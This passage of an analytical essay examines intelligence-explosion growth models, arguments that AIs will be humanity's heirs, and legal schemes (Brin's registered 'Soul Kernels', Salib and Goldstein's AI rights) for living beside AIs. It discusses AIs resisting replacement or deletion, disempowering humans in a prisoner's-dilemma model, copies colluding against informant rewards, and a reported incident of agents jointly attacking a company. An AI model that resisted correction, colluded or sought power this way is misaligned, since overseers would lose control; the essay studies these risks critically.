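| ½ | (1 + *t*/2)² | 36 | 18 years |
| 1 | 1 + *t* | 11 | 99 years |
| 2 | √(1 + 2*t*) | 4.6 | about 5,000 years |

The calculation in which Yudkowsky's computers became infinitely fast after four years is a case of *p* = −1, because each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers has discussed the idea that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. *Why AI may not foom* points out that this idea leads to a single differential equation, which corresponds to *p* = 0.

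Naam's *N*² is the difficulty of designing a whole mind, not of adding the next unit of intelligence. If designing a mind of intelligence *I* takes *I*² units of work, the next small improvement takes work proportional to 2*I*, so *p* is 1. Once researchers can build on earlier work, intelligence therefore rises at a constant rate instead of stopping at 4, though this is still much slower than a hard takeoff.

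### Hardware, copies and speed

The equation assumes that the same researchers keep using the same equipment. Naam acknowledged that Baumbart's curves left out general improvements in computer hardware. Gwern thought this omission was serious, because an AI that needs more computing power for its next improvement can try to get it.

In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, the novelist William Hertling (2014) agreed with Naam that there would be no hard takeoff. He imagined a first AI that runs on 10,000 computers and tests 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, trying them all takes 1.4 years. But if computing power doubles every 18 months, the same AI will need only 100 computers after ten years and one after twenty. A cluster of 10,000 computers could then run 10,000 AIs, or a single AI thousands of times faster than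 before.

This matters because Naam had argued that the first AI more intelligent than a person would still be no match for the tens or hundreds of thousands of people behind it. He joked that it would get good job offers instead of taking over the world. He was probably right about the first such AI, but his argument does not cover a large population of copies.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, uses the same growth equation and shows how copies can change *p*. Some economists treat the rate of progress in a technology *A* as proportional to *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*), where *L* is the number of researchers. Here *β* reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and *λ* is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If the researchers are AIs and *A* is the efficiency with which they use their computers,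 doubling *A* lets a fixed stock of computers run twice as many of them. *L* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the exponent on *A* becomes 1 + *λ* − *β*. In the notation above, *p* equals *β* − *λ*.

Suppose *β* is 0.4 and *λ* is 0.6. With a fixed number of researchers, *p* is 0.4 and growth is slower than exponential. If the researchers are AIs that multiply as they become more efficient, *p* is −0.2 and the equation leads to an explosion. Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases. The AIs become more efficient but no cleverer, so the model may understate how fast they could improve.

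The equation also leaves out the time each cycle of improvement takes, which would slow an explosion. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. If AIs cannot shorten the cycle below some minimum time, intelligence may still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot become infinite on a definite date. This is limited comfort, since even a steady tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

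### Why nobody can calculate the exponent

Naam suggested that improving intelligence might be exponentially difficult, like finding the shortest route through many cities. Gwern replied that people rarely need a perfect answer to such problems. For example, researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. The difficulty of finding an ideal mind is therefore weak evidence that a better one would be hard to find.

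Naam's real-world example was Intel. The company used tens of thousands of people, and probably millions of processor cores, to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. Yet processors kept doubling in power at roughly constant intervals. This is exponential growth, the case of *p* = 0. But chipmakers had to keep adding staff and money to maintain it, so each improvement must have been harder than the last. This supports Naam's view that difficulty rises, but it is weaker evidence about how fast AIs doing research could progress, because a better processor did not give Intel cleverer engineers or free copies of its best ones.

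The exponent also depends on how people measure intelligence. Chess Elo ratings, for example, are based on the logarithm of a player's strength. A program that gains the same number of Elo points every year improves linearly on that scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Measuring by Elo gives a *p* of 1, while measuring by odds gives a *p* of 0. But taking a logarithm cannot turn an explosion into ordinary growth, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite is also infinite.

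Measurements of early progress might not show which kind of growth is under way. With the same starting point as in the table, intelligence after one year is about 2.6 if *p* is 0.1, 2.7 if *p* is 0 and 2.9 if *p* is −0.1. These values would be hard to tell apart with existing tests, yet only the last case becomes infinite after ten years. *The AI explosion might never happen* describes a similar threshold in the returns to software research. Only evidence from actual AI research can show which side of the threshold that research is on. In a September 2026 essay, Naam looked again for signs of an explosion.

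### Danger without an explosion

In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a 2014 debate with the futurist George Dvorsky, Naam agreed that the risks of technology grow with its power and expected an arms race in autonomous weapons. He never claimed that slow progress would make AI harmless. He mainly objected to the word "Singularity", which suggested to him a quantity that suddenly becomes infinite. Dvorsky replied that nobody expected infinity, only a rapid rise to a very high level.

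Naam also doubted that companies would want an AI with a will of its own, because nobody wants to buy a car that might refuse to drive into certain neighbourhoods. Hertling answered that customers do want initiative, for instance in a car that finds a faster route by itself. His answer also applies to Wallace. Dvorsky added that an AI could do enormous damage without being conscious, which weakens Naam's argument that conscious machines are far off.

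Naam wanted to protect people by spreading the technology. Cheap genetic sequencing might help terrorists design a virus, but it also lets doctors identify new viruses quickly, and one day they might print vaccines on the spot. He thought AI could defend people against AI in the same way "if it's distributed right". Dvorsky doubted this because hackers can turn defensive software against its owners. He cited Stuxnet, a computer worm that he attributed to the United States and Israel.

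Defenders have a much better chance if Naam is right about the exponent. Suppose they are always three months behind an attacker. With the table's figures, the attacker's AI is only about 2% more intelligent than theirs after ten years if *p* is 1. If *p* is 0, the attacker is always 28% ahead, and if *p* is −1, the gap grows without limit. But even a modest lead may be enough to win if the two sides meet often. Gwern calculated that the best chess program of 2016 would have scored about 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches.

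## AIs as descendants: Moravec, Hanson and Prisco

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to replace people and welcomed the prospect, whereas Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity had lost its place to "its own artificial progeny". He compared the machines of his day to newborns that needed constant care. He thought machines would become as complex as people within a century and eventually surpass everything people know.

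Moravec based this on a theory of inheritance. Our distant ancestors inherited almost everything through their genes, but people now also inherit a vast amount of culture, stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living people to carry it on, though machines do more of the work every year. He predicted that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job". Moravec also thought biological inheritance served minds badly, since a person's genes usually survive in relatives while much of what the person has learned is lost. He wanted people to use their foresight, which evolution lacks, to help create minds with even greater foresight.

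### Hanson on changing values

Hanson puts the chance of a sudden, world-ending AI takeover below 1%, but he does not expect humans to stay in charge forever. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, a 2023 interview, Richard Hanania reports Hanson's prediction that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth and that its rulers will probably not be much like us. Hanania calls these rulers our "deformed and misshapen descendants" but still finds the prediction more cheering than Yudkowsky's forecast.

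In "AI Risk, Again", a March 2023 post that now appears in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson argued mainly against foom. He also noted that impressive new machines had set off bursts of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. In April he offered an explanation for the latest burst in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, starting from three assumptions:

- People can take on very different cultures.
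- Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy.
- Technology and the economy will probably change more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

At 50 times the present rate, 30 years would bring as much cultural change as 1,500 years do now, roughly the time since the western Roman Empire fell. Hanson concluded that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours even if nobody builds advanced AI. Those descendants might also be more powerful than us while we are still alive. In his view, people who demand "aligned" AI want it to share their values, which even their own grandchildren would not have done.

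Hanson thinks people fear AIs more than grandchildren because they see AIs as outsiders. In May, after more than a dozen recorded conversations about AI risk, he wrote in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that the best single explanation of the disagreement was how much each person "others" AIs. He said that those who feel most loyal to humans also tend to expect AIs to be selfish, deceptive, good at plotting together and less worthy of moral concern. He compared this with how people partial to their own race or nation see outsiders, and argued that these beliefs would be hard to explain without a shared bias linking them.

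But these beliefs could also come from a shared theory. Someone who thinks AI training produces alien goals has a reason to hold nearly all of them, without any prejudice. Hanson admits that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it. He also says that being on the autistic spectrum may make him more tolerant of strange ways of thinking than most people are.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, published in the magazine Quillette in August 2023, Hanson wrote that human-level AIs will be "literally our descendants". He defined a person's "genes" as the parts of that person that code for their own and their descendants' behaviour. He argued that most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years, and that people are now giving AIs a tendency to value love, friendship, art, law and liberty, which those AIs will pass on to the AIs they build.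 In *AI Is Like Our Descendants*, Hanson (2024) added that people have long been becoming more "artificial" as they learn to design more of themselves and their world.

### Prisco's "cosmic destiny and duty"

Giulio Prisco goes further than Hanson, because he thinks humanity ought to produce these successors. He reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Mindplex in *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025). He quotes the scientist James Lovelock, who wrote that humans were preparing to hand "the gift of knowing" to new kinds of intelligent beings and should not be depressed about it. Prisco calls this "our cosmic destiny and duty". He thinks it evident that something smarter will eventually replace today's humanity, and he chooses to see the replacements as his grandchildren. He prefers the young Yudkowsky, who wrote in the 1990s that people's only responsibility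 was to produce something smarter than themselves.

Prisco agrees with the older Yudkowsky that nobody can impose human values on much smarter beings. He is still hopeful, because he expects a superintelligence to have a wider range of values than people do, with room for compassion. But even a wider range of values can leave out human welfare.

Prisco's views on the distant future are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's than the title of his review suggests. He notes that they also want life from Earth, including superhuman minds, to fill the stars one day. They object to attempting this before anyone knows how to survive it. Prisco agrees that people like him should not suddenly go extinct.

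### The argument step by step

The case for regarding AIs as heirs can be set out like this:

1. Human values will change enormously even without advanced AI.
2. That would not be a catastrophe, although people alive today would dislike many of the results.
3. AIs that people build and shape with human culture are our descendants in the sense that matters.
4. The lives of these AIs will have value of their own.
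5. Therefore a future run by AIs need not be a catastrophe.

Hanson supplies most of the argument. Moravec and Prisco say more explicitly than he does that the machines will be conscious, and consciousness is the usual reason for thinking that their lives would matter.

### Value change and new kinds of mind

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote the essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI", takes Hanson's point about human values seriously. Hanson often reminds people that they are glad the ancient Greeks did not force later generations to stay Greek. Carlsmith replies that nearly any mind is glad its makers did not aim for a different one. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had prevented them from existing. He thinks we should ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, once they had understood and reflected on what came later. Aristotle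 defended slavery, but if a good explanation would have persuaded him that it was wrong, preventing its abolition would have defeated his own deeper aims.

Hanson can't give this answer, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values change. If he is right, the Greeks might still be horrified after careful reflection, and we should expect to be horrified by our descendants. Carlsmith observes that this seems to call for more control over the human future, not less concern about AI. Hanson has a practical reply. In an earlier Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he pointed out that stopping unwelcome change would take central powers strong enough to control the whole world. It is reasonable to fear such powers more than changing values. But this makes the change a lesser evil, which is a weaker claim than that it is no catastrophe.

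Values could also change further in AIs than in human descendants. Human cultures vary a great deal, but all people have much the same kind of brain. In the discussion *2012 Robin Hanson comment on Intelligence Explosion Evidence*, one reader replied to Hanson with a slogan common on LessWrong: "You have no idea how BIG mindspace is."

Yudkowsky had explained why this matters in his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile". He had no objection to a galaxy full of strange beings with pleasures he could not imagine, but he argued that even such a future depends on inheriting human values in detail, and that losing a single one could ruin it. For example, a mind that differed from ours only in never getting bored might find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time, and nobody would call the result a richer civilisation than ours.

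The example works best for one mind that controls everything. Among many AIs with different values, some might keep what others had lost. Hanson also expects AIs to inherit the details, because people will build the early ones to fill human jobs and to be comfortable to work with. Carlsmith thinks Hanson infers too quickly that AIs that fit into the human economy will have human-like values. An AI could learn to do human jobs and work well with people without sharing their values.

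Even if AIs start with good values, they might not keep them. Hanson expects AI values to drift along with human ones while AIs are a small part of the economy, and to drift with less human influence once AIs dominate it. He predicts that our AIs will be as different from an alien civilisation's AIs as we are from the aliens who built them. But the two sets of AIs could differ greatly and still bear marks of their origins even if both had lost whatever made their ancestors' lives worthwhile.

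### Who counts as an heir

*Are AIs really our descendants?*, a blog post on memetics (2024), objects that by Hanson's definition of genes, even the bacteria that leave a person's gut would count as descendants. Memetics treats ideas and habits as things that copy themselves and compete, much as genes do. The blogger agrees that AIs will probably inherit our memes but points out that they will not inherit our DNA. People carry several separate lines of inheritance, and a descendant in one can be a rival in another. On this view, opposing AI is one line of inheritance resisting another, not the "huge evolutionary mistake" Hanson called it.

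Moravec had described the same facts in a similar way, writing that DNA would lose an evolutionary race to a new competitor. The blogger is right that Hanson's definition hides this contest. But neither account of evolution shows whom people ought to favour. Adopting a child is not a mistake just because the parents' genes gain nothing from it, and people have no duty to a machine just because it carries their ideas forward.

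Hanson also compares creating new kinds of minds to settling new places. Someone might want to keep everyone on Earth because space settlers could one day outnumber and kill the people who stayed. Hanson would answer that both groups are our descendants and that no rivalry exists yet. He accepts that once the settlers exist, each side may reasonably favour itself. But Hanson's own forecast of rapid change implies that people living now may still be alive when powerful AIs arrive. They would have good reason to care whether those AIs intended to kill them, just as people on Earth would if settlers might come back to kill them.

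Hanson replies that human heirs might be violent too, and in his April post he asked readers how sure they were that fast-changing human descendants would not kill earlier generations. This is a fair challenge to anyone who fears only machines, but it does not make the killing acceptable. Heirs ordinarily receive what the previous owner gives or leaves them, and many legal systems prevent murderers from inheriting from their victims. Hanson does not welcome a violent takeover either. He relies on law and competition to prevent one, and warns that AIs might revolt if people enslave them.

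One reader of that post said he and his friends welcomed new technology in general but feared superhuman AI because humans had wiped out many less intelligent species. Another thought Hanson gave too little attention to the fact that everyone dies in one of the two futures he compared. Neither reader objected to ordinary cultural change.

Prisco accepts that a superintelligence might destroy the Earth, but says that a gunman might also kill him tomorrow and he will still go out. A person who goes out takes that risk mainly for himself. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people is 8,000 expected deaths, and most of those people have not agreed to the risk. Prisco anticipates this objection and answers that a single person with an engineered plague could also kill everyone, and that a superintelligence could help catch that person. It would help only if it were on our side, which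 is the point in dispute.

### Consciousness

Moravec saw the beginnings of awareness in the way robots model the world around them, and believed it would develop into consciousness like ours. If he was wrong, our AI descendants might have no experiences at all. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom described a society with astonishing technology and great wealth but nobody in it to benefit, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Competition could produce such a world if unconscious systems did the same work as conscious ones more cheaply.

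In his April essay for Quillette, Hanson declined to speculate about when AIs might turn from tools into conscious agents, saying it would not much affect his analysis. The question may not matter much to an analysis of wages and property, but it does matter to the claim that AIs are worthy heirs. A reader of Hanson's May post asked whether a world of automated factories making self-driving cars, with no people left, would count as a good future with different values or as a loss. Hanania reports that Hanson thinks even Hanania's computer has subjective experiences, which suggests an answer. If Hanson is right, a world of machines would contain some experience, though not necessarily good lives.

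Prisco thinks that whether people accept AIs as conscious depends partly on their attitude. In his account of the January 2026 debate for Mindplex, he urged readers to get used to thinking of AIs as conscious persons, and said that he always thanks his "AI friends" and says goodbye to them. He was encouraged by Kurzweil's prediction that people will come to treat AIs as conscious whether or not scientists can prove it. But if people do this without proof, Bostrom's fear is harder to dismiss, because they might hand the world to machines that feel nothing and believe they had done something generous.

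Yudkowsky's side does not object to minds made of silicon. Carlsmith notes that people like Yudkowsky are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel. Both sides find ems the easiest AIs to accept, because a working copy of a human brain would start with human values and be more likely than other AIs to have human experiences. Hanson regards ems as far more "human" than other kinds of AI.

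If machines become conscious, their makers will have duties to them. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) reports the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that our moral relation to such robots would be more like that of parents to children than that between human strangers. Parents must look after the children they have, but they have no duty to create as many as possible, and they may try to raise kind ones. Hanson calls the demand for aligned AI a demand for enslavement or mind control, much as some Extropians had said of Friendly AI. Carlsmith answers by imagining a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. He argues that someone who diverts the boulder to another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, has not brainwashed Sally.

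### Consent

Nobody needs the permission of everyone alive to have a child, even though that child's generation will one day run the world. The machine successors Moravec imagined could claim the same right if they simply outlived and outnumbered us. But being our descendants would not excuse killing people or taking what they need to live.

Hanson worries that asking for consent would stop progress altogether. He thinks most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them, and that progress owes something to "widespread ignorance of future change". This may be true, but most of those changes left people alive to benefit from them or complain, whereas no humans would be left if AIs replaced everyone.

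Prisco objects to a ban on advanced AI by asking who "the authorities" would be, and says they might be neither wise nor honest. The same question applies to the companies that build advanced AI, because they would be deciding for everyone with even less claim than a government to represent the public.

Some enthusiasts seem to assume that others agree. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner where, by one guest's paraphrase, the host told a room of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to have children biologically, and that they were lucky because they could upload their minds instead. The guests could make that choice for themselves, but the host was speaking of all humans.

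Goertzel also calls AGIs humanity's mind children, but he insists that people who do not want to be modified must be able to continue as they are. AIs would then be heirs alongside humans, and each person could decide whether to join them. This condition meets the objection about consent better than anything in Moravec or Prisco. But once AIs were far more powerful than people, unmodified humans would keep this choice only as long as the AIs respected it. Goertzel hopes compassion would make them do so, whereas Hanson puts more trust in law.

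## Law and rights for AIs in place of shared values

Hanson expects people and AIs with different values to live together much as nations do, by trading and keeping to laws both sides accept, so he does not rely on AIs being kind. David Brin wants AIs to have registered identities and to expose one another's crimes. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want courts to let AIs own property and enforce contracts. If any of these plans worked, people could live safely beside AIs even if nobody had managed to set the AIs' goals correctly.

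These plans treat AIs as legal persons, or nearly so. A legal person is anything that can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and they don't have to be conscious or kind to qualify. Whether AIs have experiences matters much less to these plans than to the idea that AIs are humanity's heirs.

### A country to live in, then to retire in

Hanson made his case for law in 2009, after asking his law and economics students what kind of robots they would want in the future. By "robots" he meant AIs of every kind. Most wanted robots that were short, stupid, short-lived and easy to kill, with no values of their own. When he asked what should happen if he became a robot, they said he should lose all his human privileges. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, most of the roughly two dozen experts would accept robots with vast abilities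 and high status, but they thought it very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the main point.

Hanson asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. They would want to know some of the people there, find work that used their skills, buy what they liked cheaply, and have little fear of robbery or murder. They would not compare countries by their answers to a survey of values, or look for a nation of sickly, stupid people. Hanson argued that people should judge immigrants and robots in much the same way. As long as robots are not vastly more capable than humans, people should want them to be as capable as possible, because capable partners have more to offer in trade.

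The robots' tastes would still matter a little. Robots that loved hiking would crowd the trails, while robots that shared a person's taste in food would make that food easier to buy. But Hanson thought people need not care much what robots wanted if the robots got it mainly by voluntary exchange.

Later, when robots are vastly more capable, the choice becomes more like picking a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they care mostly about whether their neighbours will respect their property. As a safeguard, Hanson proposed that robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that they use with humans. They would then presumably hesitate to suspend that law for humans, because doing so would put their own property in doubt. He hoped that humans' "retirement income" would then buy them a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

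Hanson thought the economy might double every month. If it did, $100 invested at that rate of growth would become about $400,000 in a year. But someone with nothing to invest would still have nothing, and the investor would keep the money only if robots respected the investor's property rights.

Hanson developed the argument in *Seek Peace, Not Values*, a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had warned that a powerful AI with the wrong values would bring disaster by human standards, even if it was merely indifferent to whether humans existed. Hanson thought this resembled the fear of foreigners, for which he found three possible reasons:

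- **Fear of strangers.** Our distant ancestors could keep the peace only with people they knew. Modern people also have trade, contracts, law and treaties, which work as long as each side can translate the other's language and predict how it will behave.
- **Fear of being outbid.** Richer newcomers may buy up things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. This problem gets worse when the newcomers have the same tastes, so it is a reason to prefer robots with different values.
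- **Fear of war and theft.** This danger is real, but nations limit it by making commitments and monitoring one another, and these methods need little sympathy between the two sides.

Hanson thought Chalmers had given no reason to fear robots beyond these three. He told commenters who misunderstood him that he did not consider robots harmless or their values irrelevant. He thought the obsession with values distracted people from better ways to keep the peace. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances would include both, and that they use the same institutions for dealings within each group and between the two.

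Hanson gave the example of cars replacing horses. People who loved working with horses could expect lower relative wages, but the horses did far worse, because most of them could no longer earn enough to pay for their keep. Hanson argued that modest savings and secure property rights could support many human descendants even if human labour lost its value. Unlike horses, humans can own property, so his plan works only if their property rights remain secure after they stop being useful.

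### Brin's rival AIs

A commenter on Hanson's 2009 argument, apparently Brin, agreed that a shared law mattered most in the long run, but added that it must prevent anyone from centralising power. The commenter thought that fair markets had existed only where something stopped the elites from cheating, and that nothing would stop a single dominant AI from doing so.

In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) complained that nearly everyone in the field assumed AI would take one of three forms: it would belong to a few giant companies and governments, spread copies of itself everywhere, or merge into one supreme machine. He compared these to feudalism, chaos and despotism respectively, and thought all three led to disaster. Goertzel once objected in conversation that, on a Marxist view of history, such arrangements had eventually broken down and produced the present world.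 This is little comfort to people living under them, and a despot that never dies might last much longer than a human one.

In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul*, Brin proposed a fourth form, in which AIs are separate individuals of roughly equal strength. He argued that only rivalry with other powerful people has ever restrained the powerful, as when lawyers, companies or scientists expose one another's mistakes. He expected that humans would soon be too slow to catch AIs that cheat, but that other AIs would be fast enough. He called for a system that would work roughly as follows.

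1. Every AI above a certain level of ability has a registered name and a "Soul Kernel", a small part of itself that stays in a particular piece of computer hardware. The rest of it can run anywhere.
2. Customers and other AIs can contact the kernel to check which AI they are dealing with, much as a shopkeeper might check a driving licence.
3. People, institutions and friendly AIs refuse to do business with any AI that fails the check. Weaker AIs need a registered one to vouch for them.
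4. AIs earn extra memory, processing power or other resources by exposing bad behaviour in their rivals.
5. An AI that loses its kernel through a legal judgment must find another trusted host, offer a better version of itself, or live as an outlaw.

Brin preferred hardware to a purely digital identity because a clever AI might forge a digital one. He thought refusing to do business would work faster than regulation, which needs political agreement and tempts countries to opt out. He did not describe the courts that would judge the accused, and he admitted he didn't know whether the plan would work. The idea has older roots. A text hosted by the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, calls it "Reciprocal Accountability" and credits Moravec's *Mind Children* as an early and influential statement of it.

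A registered identity helps to establish who committed a crime, but somebody still has to report it. Suppose 20 AIs plan to seize everything humans own and divide it equally. Each expects 5%, so a reward worth 6% should persuade any one of them to inform on the rest. The more conspirators there are with separate interests, the smaller the reward needed, as Brin hopes. But if the 20 are copies that care only about one common goal, each expects the plot to devote everything to that goal, so a reward of 6% would not tempt any of them. Registering them separately would not give them separate interests. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did work together in an unauthorised attack on the company Hugging Face, as the evaluation group METR reported.

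The rewards could also undermine Brin's plan, which needs AIs of roughly equal strength. If the best informers receive more processing power, they will become stronger than the others. An AI might also win a reward by framing a rival. Human judges would then have to choose between two accounts they were too slow to check, or leave the decision to a third AI.

### The conflict as a prisoner's dilemma

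In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which AI systems are property with no rights or duties, and owners may alter or delete them at will. A company gains, for example, by replacing an AI whose goals match its own by 40% with one whose goals match by 80%, so the first AI has a reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disempower humans in general. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting down the AI, while everyone else bears much of the risk.

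Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah forbade government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying. State law mostly governs contracts, property and compensation for harm in the United States, so these measures conflict directly with what Salib and Goldstein recommend.

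Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can plan strategically, and are moderately powerful, meaning too strong for people to control reliably but too weak to be sure of winning a war. They treat humans and AIs as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently. The table shows their payoffs, with the AI's first in each cell. They chose the numbers for illustration, and only their order matters at this stage.

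| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI holds back** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI does better by attacking whatever humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they hold back. Humans also do better by attacking in either case. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

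Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to destroy it. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving it a basic right not to be deleted, while its owners still make it work for them. Suppose that under this right an obedient AI gets 1,500 that would otherwise go to humans, who keep 3,500. The AI now prefers obedience to war, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone.

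But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the right has to transfer more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient and less than 999 to satisfy humans, which is impossible. The AI would also doubt that humans would keep a promise that took so much from them, especially if they expected the AI to grow stronger and wanted to strike first.

### How contracts change the payoffs

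Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, hold property and use tort law to seek compensation from people who harm them. An AI needs property rights to keep what it earns, and tort rights so that nobody can force it into a bad bargain by threatening to destroy it.

A treaty in which humans and AIs promised never to attack each other would be useless, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small agreements. A company might give an AI some computing time to use as it liked, in return for a vaccine design. In the model, each side gains 3 when both keep such a bargain. Without a court, a side that cheats by taking the goods and giving nothing back gets 5, and the other gets 0. If a court makes the cheater pay damages and legal costs, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

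An attacker could win 5,000, but only once, while each bargain gains a side 3. If the two sides keep trading, each will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 bargains. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade eventually becomes worth more than any attack.

This conclusion depends on the model's convenient assumption that a player who trades for a thousand rounds and then attacks ends up with the same total, 5,000, as one who attacks at the start. A real AI would presumably keep much of what it had earned. Before each new bargain, it would compare what it could gain by attacking with what it could still gain from trade, so its past gains would not make it any more peaceful.

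The future gains from trade depend on how long trade is likely to last. Suppose trade has a probability *h* of ending after each round, perhaps because humans repeal the AI's rights. The expected value of continuing is then 3/*h*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *h* is below 0.06%. If *h* is 1%, the value is only 300. Salib and Goldstein say in a note that discounting the future would generally just require more rounds of trade, but no number of rounds would be enough at a constant discount rate above 0.06% per round. Their numbers are schematic, and real trade might be worth far more or grow over time. But the model also leaves out the possibility that a victorious AI could invest what it had seized.

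Even when trade is worth more than war, each side has to trust the other. If humans are about to attack, the AI still does better by attacking than by waiting. Let *C* be the value of lasting peace to the AI and *q* the probability that humans will not attack. Holding back is worth *qC*, and attacking is worth 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*). Holding back is therefore better when

*q* > 1,000/(*C* − 4,000)

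If *C* is 5,001, the AI needs to be 99.9% sure that humans will keep the peace. If *C* is 6,000, it needs to be more than 50% sure, and if *C* is 14,000, only 10%. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans could force weak AIs to work, so granting them rights instead would show that humans meant to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade encourages peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past, and an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A survey of the literature found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But heavy trade did not prevent the First World War, which Salib and Goldstein mention as a possible example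 of a country attacking before a rival became too strong.

### When humans have little to sell

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human labour remaining valuable to AIs for a long time. They defend this assumption with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could spend more of its processing power on primes.

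This argument works best if AIs are short of computer chips, which people don't need to live. If AIs are short of energy, feeding people and keeping them warm uses the resource the AIs want most. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might then take control of the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee anyone a living wage. It shows that two parties can gain from trade, but the weaker party's share may be less than it needs to survive. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work after cars arrived, but most could not do enough valuable work to cover the cost of their food and stabling.

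The destruction caused by war might protect people for longer. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each side can expect 40% of the original resources from war, so both prefer a settlement that gives them more. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it can expect 76% and humans 4%. A peaceful bargain is still possible, but humans might get as little as 4%. If the AI could also win without destroying anything, humans would have nothing to bargain with.

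To deter war, Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. They accept that rights could increase the danger. A moderately powerful AI might use its earnings to grow so strong that it no longer needed to trade, and then win a war it would once have lost. They would therefore deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves freely, or to keep their activities private, and would impose heavy penalties on those that secretly gained power. Humans would have to enforce these limits on AIs that had strong reasons to evade them.

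If human labour did become worthless, people would have to fall back on the property rights in Hanson's retirement plan. Salib and Goldstein's notes include a historical example that bears on whether those rights would survive. The Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and confiscated their wealth. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal because they could not recover loans to people the Inquisition had imprisoned. This supports Hanson's view that robbing one group damages everyone's commerce. But the damage did not stop the Inquisition, so those robbing a group may continue even when the whole economy suffers.

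AIs might also have less use for law than people do. The abstract of the University of Oxford lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) argues that general rules help people because they have limited memories, show favouritism and struggle to coordinate on a large scale. Advanced AIs may not have these limits. AIs with different goals would still have conflicting interests and need a way to make reliable promises, but they might do this by inspecting one another's programs, which humans could not take part in. AIs would then no longer need human law to keep the peace among themselves, so Hanson's safeguard would fail without anyone breaking the law.

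AIs that still used human law might change it. Hanson noted that immigrants in a democracy could vote to overturn the law that protects everyone else. Salib and Goldstein don't think AIs need the vote, since foreign companies and immigrants without it usually keep their property. They argue that governments don't tax these groups into ruin because their business is too useful to lose. By the same reasoning, AIs that held political power would have reason to protect humans only as long as humans were useful to them.

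### Votes, debts and copies

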